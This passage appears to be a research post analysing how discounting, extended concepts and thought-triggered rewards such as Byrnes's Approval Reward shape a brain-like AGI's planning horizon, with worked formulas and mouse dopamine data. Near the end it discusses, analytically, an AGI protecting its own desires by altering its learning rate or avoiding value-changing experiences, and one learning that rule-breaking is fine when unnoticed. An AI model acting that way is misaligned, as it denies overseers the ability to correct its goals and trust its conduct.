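The person in the example turns down the jelly bean because the thought they are judging includes the injury. "Eat the jelly bean and lose an arm tomorrow" is a different thought from "eat the jelly bean", and a brain that has learned what injuries are like can give the first thought a low valence. The steering subsystem might also react to the thought itself with an immediate negative reward. The jelly bean is therefore a good example of people judging a plan by its imagined outcome, but it doesn't show that replacing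 summation with a switch makes an agent farsighted.

Delay doesn't affect the switch circuit simply because Byrnes left discounting out of his basic model, but he puts it back in when he speculates about behavior. A reader asked why a slot machine that pays out at random is more compelling than one that pays out on a fixed schedule. Byrnes compared a machine that wins on 5% of pulls with one that wins on every twentieth pull. He suggested that just after a win on the fixed machine, the plan "pull the lever 20 times" might not be very motivating, partly because the effort is boring and partly because the reward is distant in time. He added that the answer would depend on how steep an animal's hyperbolic discounting is. This was an off-the-cuff reply, but it means he expects delay to make some plans less attractive.

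### Adding a discount factor to an extended concept

Byrnes gives no formula for working out whether extended concepts would still make an agent farsighted if its learning rule included a discount factor. The calculations below are not his.

Take the simplest case. A concept switches on, stays exactly the same for $N$ steps, and switches off when a reward $R$ arrives on the last of them. The evaluator has no other input, so it has a single value, $w$, for the whole wait. On each of the $N-1$ waiting steps, TD learning pulls $w$ towards $\gamma w$. On the last step it pulls $w$ towards $R$. Learning settles when these pulls cancel:

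$$(N-1)(\gamma w - w) + (R - w) = 0$$

which gives

$$w = \frac{R}{1 + (N-1)(1-\gamma)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $N = 1{,}000$, the denominator is 10.99, so $w$ is about $0.09R$. If the evaluator could tell all 1,000 steps apart, the value at the start would be $\gamma^{999}R$, or about $0.00004R$. The extended concept makes the value at the start of the plan about 2,000 times as large, but discounting still removes 91% of the reward.

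That can change the agent's choice. The discounted planner described earlier preferred 1 unit now to 1,000 units in 1,000 steps. An agent that values the later reward through one unchanging concept puts it at 91 units, so it waits. It will wait up to about 99,900 steps for the 1,000 units rather than take 1 unit now, while the planner will wait up to 687. At 0.3 seconds per step, that is a little over eight hours for the agent and three and a half minutes for the planner.

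The formula is also the hyperbolic discount formula, with $k = 1-\gamma$ and a delay of $N-1$ steps, even though the learning rule multiplies by the same gamma at every step. It applies when comparing plans of different lengths, each with its own concept. But it wouldn't reproduce the change of mind in the million-dollar example, because each plan keeps the same value throughout the wait.

If the vacation concept were active for all 8.64 million steps of the month, its value at $\gamma = 0.99$ would be about $R/86{,}400$. That is far more than exponential discounting leaves, but still too little to get someone to apply for a passport. Byrnes's outages could help. If learning pauses whenever the planner turns to something else, $N$ counts only the steps on which she is thinking about the vacation. Three hours of such thoughts over the month would make 36,000 steps and a value of about $R/361$,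 which is still less than 0.3% of the full reward.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the evaluator can't tell early steps from late ones. Someone going to lunch knows whether she is on the bus or at the table. Suppose the agent can distinguish several equal stages of the wait, each $m$ steps long, and learns a separate value for each. The last stage has the value $R/(1+(m-1)(1-\gamma))$, and every earlier stage has the value of the next one multiplied by

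$$\frac{\gamma}{1+(m-1)(1-\gamma)}$$

For a wait of 1,000 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$, the value at the start depends on the number of stages as follows.

| Stages the agent can tell apart | Value at the start, as a share of the reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.0009 |
| 100 | 0.00007 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 |

Ten stages are enough to lose most of the benefit. In practice an evaluator would probably use both the unchanging concept and the changing details. After one or two lunches, the shared concept would dominate, and the guess would be high from the start. After many more, the evaluator could learn to tell the bus from the table, and discounting would gradually lower the value of the earlier stages. An extended concept would then protect new or rare plans more than familiar ones. People take so few vacations that this decline might hardly begin for a vacation, but a daily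 commute is repeated often enough for it to happen.

The calculation also assumes that every run ends in the reward, that nothing of value follows it, and that the learning rate is small. With a large learning rate, $w$ rises sharply after each reward and falls during each wait instead of settling at one value. The result still depends on gamma without these assumptions. If gamma is 1, as in Byrnes's simplified circuit, every entry in the right-hand column of the table becomes 1.

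Extended concepts therefore reduce the need for repeated experience much more than they reduce the effect of discounting. They let an agent learn from one lunch that lunch is worth the bus ride, but a discount factor in the learning rule still makes long rides look worse than short ones.

### Scoring the imagined outcome itself

So far the evaluator has judged a thought by what usually follows it. It could also judge what the thought is about.

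Byrnes's essay *My AGI Threat Model* describes an agent that judges imagined plans. Its planner uses the world model to predict what a plan would bring about, and the value function to judge whether that would be desirable. The value function takes its input from concepts in the world model, so it can rate football as good or bad, or even the idea that the universe is infinite, which no hardwired reward circuit could detect. His related essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a "desirability function" that scores how desirable a plan, scenario or thought is.

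That description doesn't require a penalty for delay. If the vacation planner thinks "a week at the beach in November", the date is one feature of the thought, along with the price, the company and the weather. The evaluator might give the date a lot of weight or none, whereas a discounted planner has to value later rewards less.

An agent that learned all its values with a discounted rule can still score an imagined plan without discounting for how far off it is. Suppose a person learns how good candy is while eating it, and the concept "eating candy" is active for ten steps before the sweetness registers. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the formula above gives the concept a value of $0.92R$. When she later imagines eating candy next week, the imagined scene contains the same concept, so the evaluator can give it much the same score. That score is discounted for the three seconds between thinking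 of the candy in her hand and tasting it, but not for the week.

The same point shows up in the planner's formula. The discounted planner scored the end of its imagined stretch as $\gamma^H V(\hat s_H)$, where $H$ is the number of steps it imagined, and $H$ turned out to make no difference. Take away the factor $\gamma^H$ and leave everything else as it was. A reward of 1,000 in 1,000 steps now scores

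$$V(\hat s_H) = 1000 \times 0.99^{\,1000-H}$$

for any $H$ up to 1,000. An agent that imagines 400 steps ahead gives it 2.4, which is already better than 1 unit now. An agent that imagines the whole way gives it the full 1,000. In general, the agent prefers the larger reward up to a delay of about $H + 687$ steps, so a better imagination now directly extends its effective horizon. Both agents have the same value function, trained with the same gamma. They differ only in how they use it to score a plan.

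The vacation planner can jump straight from the passport office to the beach without imagining the month between them in steps of 0.3 seconds. Such jumps may also affect learning. In Byrnes's circuit, when the context changes without an override, the new guess becomes the training target for the old one. Suppose the planner thinks "renew my passport" and, 0.3 seconds later, "then I'll be on the beach". If the rule includes a gamma of 0.99, the value of the passport thought moves towards 99% of the beach thought's value. The rule thus applies gamma once, for the step between the two thoughts, rather than for each of the 8.64 million steps between the passport office and the beach. Byrnes doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows if his rule applies to successive thoughts about a plan as it does to successive moments of carrying it out.

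*My AGI Threat Model* needs some process of this kind. In one example, an AGI values inventing a better microscope and realizes that a smaller laser would make the invention possible. The value function must then be able to mark the smaller laser as valuable too. A low gamma would be a serious obstacle if the AGI had to learn this by building lasers and waiting for microscopes, but a very small one if it can learn by thinking of the laser and then the microscope.

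### Demski's objection

*My AGI Threat Model* warned that an AGI's value function might differ from its reward function. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the two should differ. In standard reinforcement learning, the correct value function is the solution to the Bellman equation for a given reward function and world model, so the useful question is whether the agent's value function matches that solution.

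Byrnes answered that he had been vague about what the value function evaluates, and described two extremes. At one, the planner imagines a long sequence of actions and consequences, and the value function evaluates how good the whole sequence is. At the other, the agent imagines nothing, and the value function estimates the reward to expect from a situation or action if the agent keeps behaving as usual.

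Byrnes thinks the brain judges plans both by picturing their outcomes and by using values stored from past experience. A person might put on his shoes because he pictures himself back home ten minutes later, eating candy from the store. His value function is then approximating the reward he will get when he eats it. After many trips, putting on his shoes may become a habit. His brain has stored the fact that good things follow, so he no longer needs to picture the candy. Byrnes sees these as the ends of a continuum. In between, for example, a person can deliberately plan to reach a situation that brings no immediate reward but has a high stored value.

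Demski wasn't satisfied, because a value function also has to count what happens afterwards. If the reward is for being high up, a child at the top of a slide is getting a high reward, but the position has a low value because she'll soon be at the bottom. Likewise, a value function that evaluates the trip to the candy store should count the slump after the sugar wears off, even if the imagined sequence ends before then. Byrnes partly agreed. He said he should have compared the value function with the *sum* of rewards, and the essay now does so. But he added that the agent can't look up the rewards for an imagined future, so it has to predict them, and its predictions may be wrong.

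The two were arguing about what makes a value function correct, not about discounting. But Demski's standard has implications for discounting, because the Bellman solution includes the discount when $\gamma$ is below 1. Ten minutes is 2,000 steps of 0.3 seconds, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ the correct value of candy ten minutes away is about two billionths of its reward. By that standard, a person who puts on his shoes for the candy has made a huge error.

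Demski is right about the definition, but the fact that a value is wrong by the Bellman standard affects the agent's behavior only if something corrects the value. Training might correct it. If the candy thought stays in mind throughout the trip and the discounted rule updates its value at every step, each update lowers that value a little. For one unchanging concept over 2,000 steps, the earlier formula gives a final value of about $0.05R$. More trips would let the person distinguish the stages of the walk, and the value of the first stage would fall further. Byrnes's continuum then has the odd consequence that gamma would have its full effect on the habit of putting on shoes, which relies on stored values, and much less effect on a new plan that the person pictures through to the end.

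Byrnes's later replies to Demski suggest why the correction might stay incomplete. He compared the value function to a utility function, the standard by which an agent ranks outcomes, and the reward function to an outside editor that changes this standard from time to time. The agent chooses between imagined futures using the standard it has at that moment. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* develops the same idea with an agent that acts on its desires and a "little demon" that edits them to match the rewards. The demon follows simple rules without understanding the world. For example, when a reward is better or worse than predicted, it adjusts the desirability of whatever the agent happens to be thinking about. Gamma would be part of the demon's editing rule, so it would influence which desires the agent ends up with, but the agent wouldn't have to use it when planning.

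Demski found this picture reasonable, though he warned that the whole arrangement was a mess and that it would be hard to rule out bad interpretations of the rewards. He also suggested thinking of the value function in terms of Jeffrey–Bolker decision theory, which assigns an expected utility to any event, not just the agent's current situation. On that view, "we spend a week at the beach in November" can have a value of its own. The theory permits but doesn't require undiscounted judgments, in which an event in November counts as much as the same event today.

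### The condition for escaping gamma

The argument that an agent can get round its discount factor works only if the agent scores the imagined outcome without giving it less weight for being far away. A good world model isn't enough, as the discounted planner showed, and neither is an extended concept.

Builders could break the condition on purpose by making the planner multiply each outcome's score by gamma once for every step of delay. This is easy in a program that imagines the future one step at a time, because it can count the steps. It would be harder in a brain-like AGI that jumps straight to the outcome. The builders would need to get the delay from its world model, which, according to *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, will probably be a mass of unlabeled items that refer to one another. The delay would be represented somewhere in it, but not in a form that code could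 easily use.

The condition could also fail without anyone intending it. Discounted updates during a long wait might lower the value of the imagined outcome, as in the trip to the candy store. Or the evaluator might treat "a long time from now" as an unattractive feature, either because it learned to or because of something innate, like the hyperbolic discounting in Byrnes's slot-machine reply. The agent would then discount the future, but gamma alone wouldn't set the rate.

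Even when the condition holds, the agent won't necessarily act for the distant future. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* argues that an agent's desires will be somewhat inconsistent, so the same plan can seem attractive or unattractive depending on how the agent thinks about it. The vacation planner may be keen to book when she pictures the beach but reluctant when she pictures skipping restaurants for a month to pay for it. Her effective horizon would then vary with which part of the plan she was picturing.

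If the condition does hold, lowering gamma has a surprisingly weak effect. The candy concept, for example, is active for ten steps before the reward. Cutting gamma from 0.99 to 0.9 shortens the discount horizon from 100 steps to 10 and lowers the concept's value from $0.92R$ to $0.53R$, but the drop is the same whether the candy is ten minutes or ten years away. If the agent's other options lose value in the same proportion, it will make the same choices as before.

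## How could reward for a thought or an abstract goal make the far future count now?

The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of a reward according to the delay between a thought or action and the reward that follows it. If the reward arrives while the agent is still thinking about a distant outcome, the delay is zero and the weight is $\gamma^0 = 1$ for any value of $\gamma$, whether the outcome is ten minutes or ten centuries away.

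A thought about the far future can feel good now because past rewards have attached value to some concept in it, or because innate circuitry responds to the thought immediately. Gamma still has some influence over the value a concept gains from past rewards, since builders would put it in the rule that trains the valence guess, but it does not discount an immediate innate response.

### How a cake becomes a goal

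To explain learned value, Byrnes imagines that he first ate prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake, two years ago and has wanted it again ever since. Before the first bite, his cortex had already learned what cakes are, so he could think "I'm eating prinsesstårta". If asked, he would have said it was going to be delicious. But his valence guess for that thought was only mildly positive, because rewards change that guess and opinions hardly affect it.

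When he bites into the cake, taste signals go to his cortex, where they improve his knowledge of the cake, and to his brainstem, where they set off hardwired reactions, including a strong positive valence. That valence is higher than the guess, so the steering subsystem sends back a correction, which raises the guess for the thought he was having at that moment, of himself eating prinsesstårta. Byrnes calls this step *credit assignment* and says that, as a first approximation, the currently active thought gets the credit.

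The rule is crude. Byrnes retells a story from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she had found true love, but she was coming down with the flu.

Once someone has eaten a single slice, any thought that contains the cake concept gets some positive valence. Byrnes describes a sequence that starts with idly musing about the cake and moves to a hypothetical plan to get some, then a decision, and finally a fork on its way to the mouth. He thinks people learn very early in life that such thoughts tend to follow one another and that the most real ones come just before the reward. The valence guess therefore rises along the sequence, so someone musing about cake tends to move on to planning and then to phoning the bakery.

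As with the candy earlier, a discount factor in the training rule would lower the cake concept's value only to account for the seconds before the bite, not the week until the bakery delivers.

The brain can also assign credit directly across a gap of several hours. An animal that feels nauseous develops an aversion to whatever it tasted a few hours earlier. Byrnes cites work by Adaikkan and Rosenblum on neurons in the taste area of the cortex, which stay in a specially flagged state for several hours after they fire. With step-by-step updates at $\gamma = 0.99$, the meal would get only about $10^{-157}$ of the credit after three hours, or 36,000 steps of 0.3 seconds. The flagging mechanism is specialized for food poisoning, so it doesn't show that the brain can do the same for careers or pensions.

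### When the thought itself brings reward

A reader once suggested to Byrnes that people manage to pass up chocolate because the brain simulates the future and finds that abstaining will feel better in the long run. Byrnes replied that the brain rewards thoughts and plans, not just actions and situations. His example was the thought "I'm gonna go to the gym so that I can get ripped". The gym is unappealing and the muscles are appealing, but the thought contains both at once, so the brainstem can weigh them against each other immediately, and the person doesn't have to accept an unrewarding thought now to get a rewarding one later.

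But in the same reply, Byrnes said he still thinks the brain has an adjustable parameter for time-discounting, even if it works differently from the one in ordinary reinforcement learning. His example of where it matters was skipping ice cream to avoid a stomach ache. So he doesn't claim that including the outcome in the thought removes every penalty for delay.

Learned predictors let hardwired circuitry respond to a thought about muscles. In Byrnes's model, the valence guess is one of perhaps hundreds of these predictors, each trained on a different innate signal, such as crying, salivating or goosebumps. If he imagines baby kittens shivering in the cold rain, the crying predictor responds and the steering subsystem may produce tears. The steering subsystem can produce reward in the same way. Byrnes counts this as innate reward even when a learned predictor of disgust or arousal triggers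 it. He excludes only reward triggered by the valence guess, because the guess would then be confirming itself.

In another essay, *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes calls this kind of reward *non-behaviorist* because it depends partly on what the agent is thinking. A *behaviorist* reward function depends only on the agent's visible behavior and the state of the world. Curiosity is a familiar non-behaviorist reward, and Byrnes thinks human compassion and pride work this way too.

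Byrnes gives the example of Omega, an all-powerful being who offers him a series of buttons. The first would put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien so far away that nothing on its planet can ever affect Earth. In return, Omega would prevent 100,000 people from contracting HIV, so Byrnes presses it. By day ten, the button would vaporize a planet of billions of happy aliens, and his spouse would get a small bubble tea. He refuses, even though nobody would ever find out, because the thought of the aliens' suffering brings him immediate negative reward, which he compares to stubbing his toe.

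Omega's button is a harder case than a long delay, because the aliens' deaths will never affect any reward the agent receives. An agent with a behaviorist reward function would therefore press the button even with no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). A reward that responds to the agent's beliefs could make it care about the aliens at any $\gamma$.

### Pride as an immediate reward

Byrnes thinks one innate reward provides most of the motivation for people's long-term plans. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he calls it *Approval Reward*. If he is talking to someone called Zoe and they are paying attention to each other, he feels good when she seems to feel good and bad when she seems to feel bad. The reaction then generalizes to times when Zoe is absent and he only imagines what she would think of him. People end up taking pride in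 whatever their friends and idols would admire, even when nobody is watching. Byrnes guesses that this reward fires thousands of times a day.

One of Byrnes's examples is an 18-year-old who plans to become a doctor in 15 years and signs up for a chemistry class. Byrnes says the discount factor is "clearly irrelevant here", because the student has never become a doctor. Something must motivate the student now, and Byrnes thinks it is almost always Approval Reward.

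Byrnes's remark describes how a teenager plans; it doesn't predict what would happen if engineers changed gamma in an AGI. His reason also supports only part of the conclusion. The student has never been a doctor, so repeated experience can't have carried the value of being one back to the chemistry class. But a planner can discount an outcome it has never experienced, as the discounted planner with a perfect world model did. To show that gamma is irrelevant, Byrnes also needs his claim that the student's reward comes right away.

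Byrnes's other example, of someone saving money to buy a car in three months, shows how that would work. He says the saver isn't really suffering now for a reward later. Saving is partly unpleasant, but she is proud of it, and she tells her friends how it's going or imagines telling them.

Byrnes gives no formula, but the effect on discounting is easy to work out for an agent that adds up rewards. Let saving cost $c$ per step in discomfort and bring $p$ per step in pride, for $D$ steps, followed by a car worth $R$:

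$$G = (p-c)\,\frac{1-\gamma^D}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^D R$$

If pride $p$ is greater than discomfort $c$, saving is better than doing nothing at every $\gamma$, even if the car is worthless. But $\gamma$ still matters when the saver is tempted to spend the money. Suppose pride exceeds discomfort by 0.2 per step, and a concert ticket worth 5 would use up her savings and end the plan. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the future pride minus discomfort is worth 20, so she keeps saving. At $\gamma = 0.9$, it is worth only 2, so she buys the ticket. If the thought of spending her savings immediately brings 6 units of shame, however, the ticket is a net loss and she refuses it at any $\gamma$.

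Promises work similarly. A man who promised a dying friend that he would look after her garden can still feel proud each time he waters it after her death, because he imagines her approval. Byrnes notes that people can even care how they would look to a cartoon character.

Reward for a thought can make an agent patient, but it extends the agent's effective horizon only when the reward depends on what the agent believes will happen. As defined earlier, that horizon depends on whether a change in the distant outcome would change what the agent does today. Suppose the saver learns that the car will never go on sale. If she is proud of being thrifty, she may go on saving as before, in which case the car was never affecting her behavior. If she is proud of working towards a car for her family, the thought is no longer rewarding after the news, and she stops saving. Byrnes later reached a similar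 view of the Omega example. He now thinks it matters that the reward function responds to the belief that the aliens are happy.

Evidence that Approval Reward drives most long-term plans is thin. Byrnes points out that people are suspicious of plans whose first step earns no approval. When someone takes a well-paid job to give the money away (earning to give), most people assume the real motive is money and status. He adds that the practice has become more common now that a community admires it. That fits his theory, but people might also doubt such a story because generosity on that scale is rare. His cake example also leaves room for another motive. He imagines ordering a cake for next week while feeling nauseous, and suggests he might do it because he likes to see himself as having good foresight, or because the valence guess for the cake is high enough.

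### Why not just daydream?

If thinking about a good future is rewarding, an agent might just think about it instead of working toward it. In a comment on the cake example, Eli Tyre pointed out that vividly imagining a mouthful of cake activates the cake concept more strongly than looking up a cash machine on a map to get money for eggs. But looking up the cash machine is more likely to lead to actual cake.

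Byrnes accepted the point and revised his post. He now thinks some signals in the cortex distinguish a workable plan from a fantasy, though he takes no position on what they are. The valence guess learns to rely on these signals because workable plans more often end in reward. Fantasies keep some value, partly because they sometimes turn into plans and partly because they can trigger innate reward themselves.

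This answer works well for cake, where the agent soon finds out which thoughts led to a slice. It can't learn that way about an outcome it will never see, so it would have to apply a general preference for real plans that it learned from cakes, sweaters and lunches. That seems plausible for a brain that learned in infancy to tell real plans from other thoughts, but Byrnes's account doesn't guarantee it.

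The saver can daydream about owning the car, but she can't easily feel proud of saving while she spends money on a concert, because she would have to believe that she is saving. In Byrnes's model, what people perceive and know constrains what they can think, so someone at a desk in Boston can't simply think that he is scuba diving off Madagascar. A reward that depends on an agent's beliefs about its own conduct therefore gives it a reason to act, as long as it can't easily fool itself.

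### Does continued learning wear distant goals away?

The main objection to this is that the agent never stops learning. If a concept has a high value but no reward follows, learning should lower that value. An abstract goal for the distant future brings no reward in the meantime, so it would gradually lose its influence on the agent.

Byrnes gives much of this argument himself in an exchange with a reader on his page for short posts. The reader imagined someone who had trained himself to reason by estimating expected utility, a number for how good an outcome is on average. The reader suggested that such a person's long-term planning might depend mainly on those estimates, and hardly at all on his value function. Byrnes agreed that the thought "this has high utility" could come to have a high valence, but objected that calling something utility doesn't make it motivating. The person could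 declare that his utility is the fraction of the world's shirts that have an odd number of buttons. Nothing connects shirt buttons to his innate rewards, so he would see no point in increasing this "utility" and wouldn't do it.

The reader then suggested that training might have rewarded a productive way of thinking. Afterwards, the person would enjoy thinking that way and could apply it to any goal, even an arbitrary one. Byrnes answered that this treats the brain as a system that learns first and then stops learning. In his view, "the value function never stops being edited" to match innate rewards. His example is a woman who has always loved jazz but is now depressed. She puts some on, finds it unrewarding and turns it off, and she also learns that there's no point in putting it on, at least in this mood. The reader conceded that the hypothesis was unrealistic.

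Byrnes allowed that a goal can outlast the training that created it. If a student admires the teacher who told her that something is good, she may still believe it years after the course. But he attributed this to an innate reward that is still active, since she enjoys imagining that people she admires would be impressed by her. The reader also asked how a thought like "the probability of an AI catastrophe is high" could acquire a negative valence. Byrnes suggested that the valence might be copied from admired people, or that the thinker might picture the physical pain of a robot apocalypse, or a world with no more friendship.

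The jazz example is convincing for jazz because the reward is due as soon as the music starts, so its absence is obvious. A goal for the next century has no such moment within the agent's life, so the agent can't learn from experience that the reward won't come. Telling the agent this should do little to lower the goal's value, because the valence guess learns little from hearsay. Byrnes, for example, has never taken cocaine, and although he is sure it would produce very intense feelings, the thought of taking it mostly leaves him unmoved.

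In Byrnes's basic circuit, with no discounting, a guess that nothing overrides is its own training target and stays where it is. A discount factor in the rule would change that. Each step spent thinking about the goal without any reward would pull its value $w$ towards $\gamma w$:

$$w \leftarrow w\,[\,1-\alpha(1-\gamma)\,]$$

If thoughts of the goal lead only to more thoughts of the goal, then with a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.01 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the value halves after about 6,900 steps, or 35 minutes of thinking about it. At $\gamma = 0.9999$, this takes about 58 hours of thinking. This calculation isn't Byrnes's.

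Gamma therefore still has an effect. The loss it causes depends on how long the agent has spent thinking about the goal, not on the goal's date, so an outcome due in ten years loses value exactly as fast as one due in a thousand.

Occasional innate reward is enough to stop the decline. Suppose the thought triggers a reward $r$ on a fraction $q$ of the steps on which it is active, and the guess trains itself on the rest. The value then settles at

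$$w = \frac{q\,r}{q+(1-q)(1-\gamma)}$$

If the reward comes on one step in ten, $w$ is 92% of $r$ at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 53% at $\gamma = 0.9$. If it never comes, $w$ goes to zero at any $\gamma$ below 1.

### What keeps the innate reward from fading?

An innate reward for a thought depends on learned predictors, and learning could spoil those as well. The compassion predictor, for example, might learn that the suffering of absent people never leads to anything it was trained to predict. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* suggests that the brain avoids this by updating the predictor only when innate detectors for faces, voices and touch register that another person is really there. At other times its learning rate is zero, but it still responds to thoughts about people, so most of us don't learn to betray absent friends.

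A fear of spiders may last for a similar reason. If just thinking of a spider produces strong arousal, the arousal confirms the prediction, and encounters with thousands of harmless spiders may not correct it.

The paused-learning mechanism is Byrnes's hypothesis, and a commenter on the essay doubted that innate compassion reaches as far as Byrnes thinks. Through most of history, people lived alongside slaves and saw their suffering every day without much objection. The commenter argued that broad compassion comes largely from culture and explicit reasoning, and that people then come to feel it. If so, concern for strangers in the distant future probably needs social support as well as an innate circuit.

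Byrnes himself is unsure how stable such motives are. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he considers whether honesty and helpfulness depend on a balance of power that wouldn't exist between people and a superintelligent AI. He writes a dialogue in which a pessimist argues that pride needs real approval from time to time, since people do become unhinged when they are isolated or have unchecked power. An optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore for three decades and stayed fairly sane and humble. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive great differences in power, but only in certain setups.

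### A forest in 2126

Suppose a brain-like AGI wants an oak forest to stand on a certain hillside in 2126, long after its operators have shut it down. A standard discounted planner with $\gamma = 0.99$ would give the forest almost no weight, so it would never plant any acorns.

The AGI's concern for the forest is most secure if thinking about the forest triggers innate reward, perhaps felt as something like compassion for the people who will walk there or pride in having planted it. Every time the AGI thinks about the project, the reward restores the goal's value. This works even though the AGI will never see the forest, provided that the reward depends on whether it expects the trees to survive. Some people do seem to value things nobody will experience. Byrnes mentions a survey by Spencer Greenberg in which some participants cared that beautiful things exist, even deep underground where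 no one would see them.

Nearer rewards can also sustain the goal. The AGI might receive praise for each hectare planted, or satisfy its curiosity about soil. The danger is that the means become ends. Byrnes used to take out his phone because he was thinking of checking Twitter, but eventually he reached for it without knowing why. An AGI might similarly come to like planting for its own sake, and continue even after learning that a reservoir will flood the hillside in 2090. Its behavior would look farsighted, but its effective horizon would extend only to planting the next sapling.

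The goal is more likely to fade if it rests only on a reward that the AGI received long ago. A discount factor in the learning rule would lower the goal's value as the AGI thinks about it. Boredom might too, if hardwired circuitry overrides thoughts that have gone on for a long time with no result, as Byrnes supposes happened to David Burns's fear on the ladder. An AGI that rarely thinks about the forest might keep the goal longer than one that thinks about it constantly.

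Finally, the programmers or the AGI itself might stop the updates. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes a proposal in which programmers find a concept such as "human flourishing" in the AGI's world model, mark it as strongly desirable, and prevent that desire from fading. The AGI might also protect its own desires, much as Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to start wanting them. It could avoid experiences that would change its desires, or alter its own learning rate. Byrnes expects this especially from agents with goals for the distant future. A man halfway through a years-long nuclear disarmament project would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is, because the project would fail without him. An AGI that cares about the year 2126 has the same kind of reason to make sure it keeps caring.

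Even if the value stays fixed, the AGI's concept of a forest may change as it learns more, until the goal covers things its programmers would never have called a forest. The AGI would still be working toward an outcome in 2126, but perhaps not one that includes oaks.

### Goals defined over the world model

Some designs avoid the problem of missing rewards because they don't use a reward signal. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that an agent should infer a model of its environment from its observations, then use the model to compute how good things are. He wanted to prevent self-delusion, which led Aslanides's agent to the tile that made everything it perceived look maximally rewarding. An agent that scores the modeled world doesn't have that reason to tamper with its own perceptions.

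For this agent, the forest of 2126 is a part of the model like any other. The agent doesn't need to be around to collect a reward, and there is no reward signal whose absence could wear the goal away. But it can still discount. If $m_t$ is the modeled world at time $t$ and $u$ measures how good it is, builders could have the agent maximize

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t u(m_t)$$

which gives the forest the same negligible weight as before. They could also have it score the imagined history as a whole, in which case there is no gamma unless they add one. Defining goals over the model therefore gets rid of the need to experience the outcome, while leaving the treatment of delay to the builders. They also have to say in advance what the agent should look for in a model it hasn't learned yet, which is difficult if the model is a mass of unlabeled items.

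Byrnes places brain-like AGI close to this family of designs because it judges a plan by its current standards instead of trying to predict what reward it will get. Unlike in those designs, though, rewards keep changing the standards.

Animals have no programmer to give them a reward, as artificial agents can, so they have to work out for themselves how good things are. *Where Does Value Come From?* (2019), by the neuroscientists Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield, reviews theories in which animals track their present state and a desired one, and value whatever brings the two closer together. On this view, if the saver needs 9,000 dollars for her car, moving from 2,000 to 2,100 can be rewarding in itself, three months before she has the car. The AGI could likewise get a reward for every oak that takes root, much as reward shaping gives artificial agents credit for progress. This explains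 how a distant goal can motivate someone now, but only once she has adopted the goal and can tell that she is making progress.

### Leaving thought-triggered reward out

A designer could leave out the innate rewards for thoughts, and at present they would be left out by default. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* says that an AGI built as a reinforcement-learning agent will have no Approval Reward unless its programmers write it into the reward function. Nobody knows how to write it, and almost all reward functions in the research literature are behaviorist.

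Without such rewards, the AGI would lose the most straightforward way around gamma. It would feel no pride in saving and no distress about Omega's aliens. The reader who discussed shirt buttons with Byrnes proposed a similar design, in which people get innate reward only for actually impressing someone, and the value function learns to anticipate it. In that design, the value of an imagined success has to come from real ones, through a training rule that may include gamma. A goal for 2126 would have to get its value from things the agent had already found rewarding, and keep that value without any reward of its own.

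Yet Byrnes expects an AGI without Approval Reward to have preferences about the future and to act on them more single-mindedly than most people do. People seldom start a plan whose first step earns them no approval, and this AGI wouldn't have that inhibition. His prediction relies on the learned value of concepts and on a planner that scores imagined outcomes without discounting them for delay. An agent that placed no value on the idea of cake would never phone the bakery, so designers can't simply leave out the learned value of concepts.

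Removing thought-triggered rewards to make an AGI less farsighted could make it more dangerous in other ways. Byrnes argues that an AGI trained with a behaviorist reward function, one without such rewards, learns that breaking rules is fine as long as nobody notices. He thinks non-behaviorist rewards are necessary for a safe AGI trained by reinforcement learning, but not sufficient, because one of them, curiosity, makes the problem worse.

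## What does the evidence from human and animal brains show?

In mice, the signal that probably trains the value function discounts so steeply that a reward ten seconds away hardly counts. People, however, will turn down money today for a larger sum in two years. They become a little more patient when they vividly imagine the future, which fits Byrnes's view that people judge plans by their imagined outcomes. But they still discount future rewards, and people whose brain damage prevents them from imagining the future seem about as patient as anyone else.

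### How far does the dopamine signal reach?

Dopamine neurons are the usual candidate for the source of the brain's training signal. Many neuroscientists think their firing carries the error in TD learning, $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$.

Suppose an animal unexpectedly smells something that means water is coming. It hasn't received any water yet, so $r_t$ is zero, and it wasn't expecting any, so $V(s_t)$ is close to zero. That leaves $\gamma V(s_{t+1})$. The neuron's burst of firing should therefore follow the discounted value of the water, and comparing the bursts for short and long waits gives the neuron's discount factor.

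Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, tried this with eight mice. Each of four odors signaled a drop of water after a different delay, either 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. The mice started licking later when the odor signaled a longer wait, so they had learned the delays. The team recorded 78 dopamine neurons and analyzed the 50 that passed its quality checks. The average burst of firing was smaller for longer waits, as expected, but the neurons varied widely. Some fired strongly only for the shortest wait, while others responded gradually less as the wait got longer.

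The discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. A discount factor of $\gamma$ per second gives a discount horizon of $-1/\ln\gamma$ seconds, which is about 1.7 seconds for the average. With steps of 0.3 seconds, the average is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.84 per step. The table shows how much of the water's value would remain at each delay for an average neuron and for neurons one standard deviation above and below it. The last row is an imaginary neuron with a discount horizon of an hour.

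| Discount factor per second | Discount horizon | Left at 0.6 s | Left at 1.5 s | Left at 3.75 s | Left at 9.375 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.0 s | 53% | 21% | 2% | 0.005% |
| 0.56 | 1.7 s | 71% | 42% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 0.77 | 3.8 s | 85% | 68% | 38% | 9% |
| 0.9997 | 1 hour | 99.98% | 99.96% | 99.9% | 99.7% |

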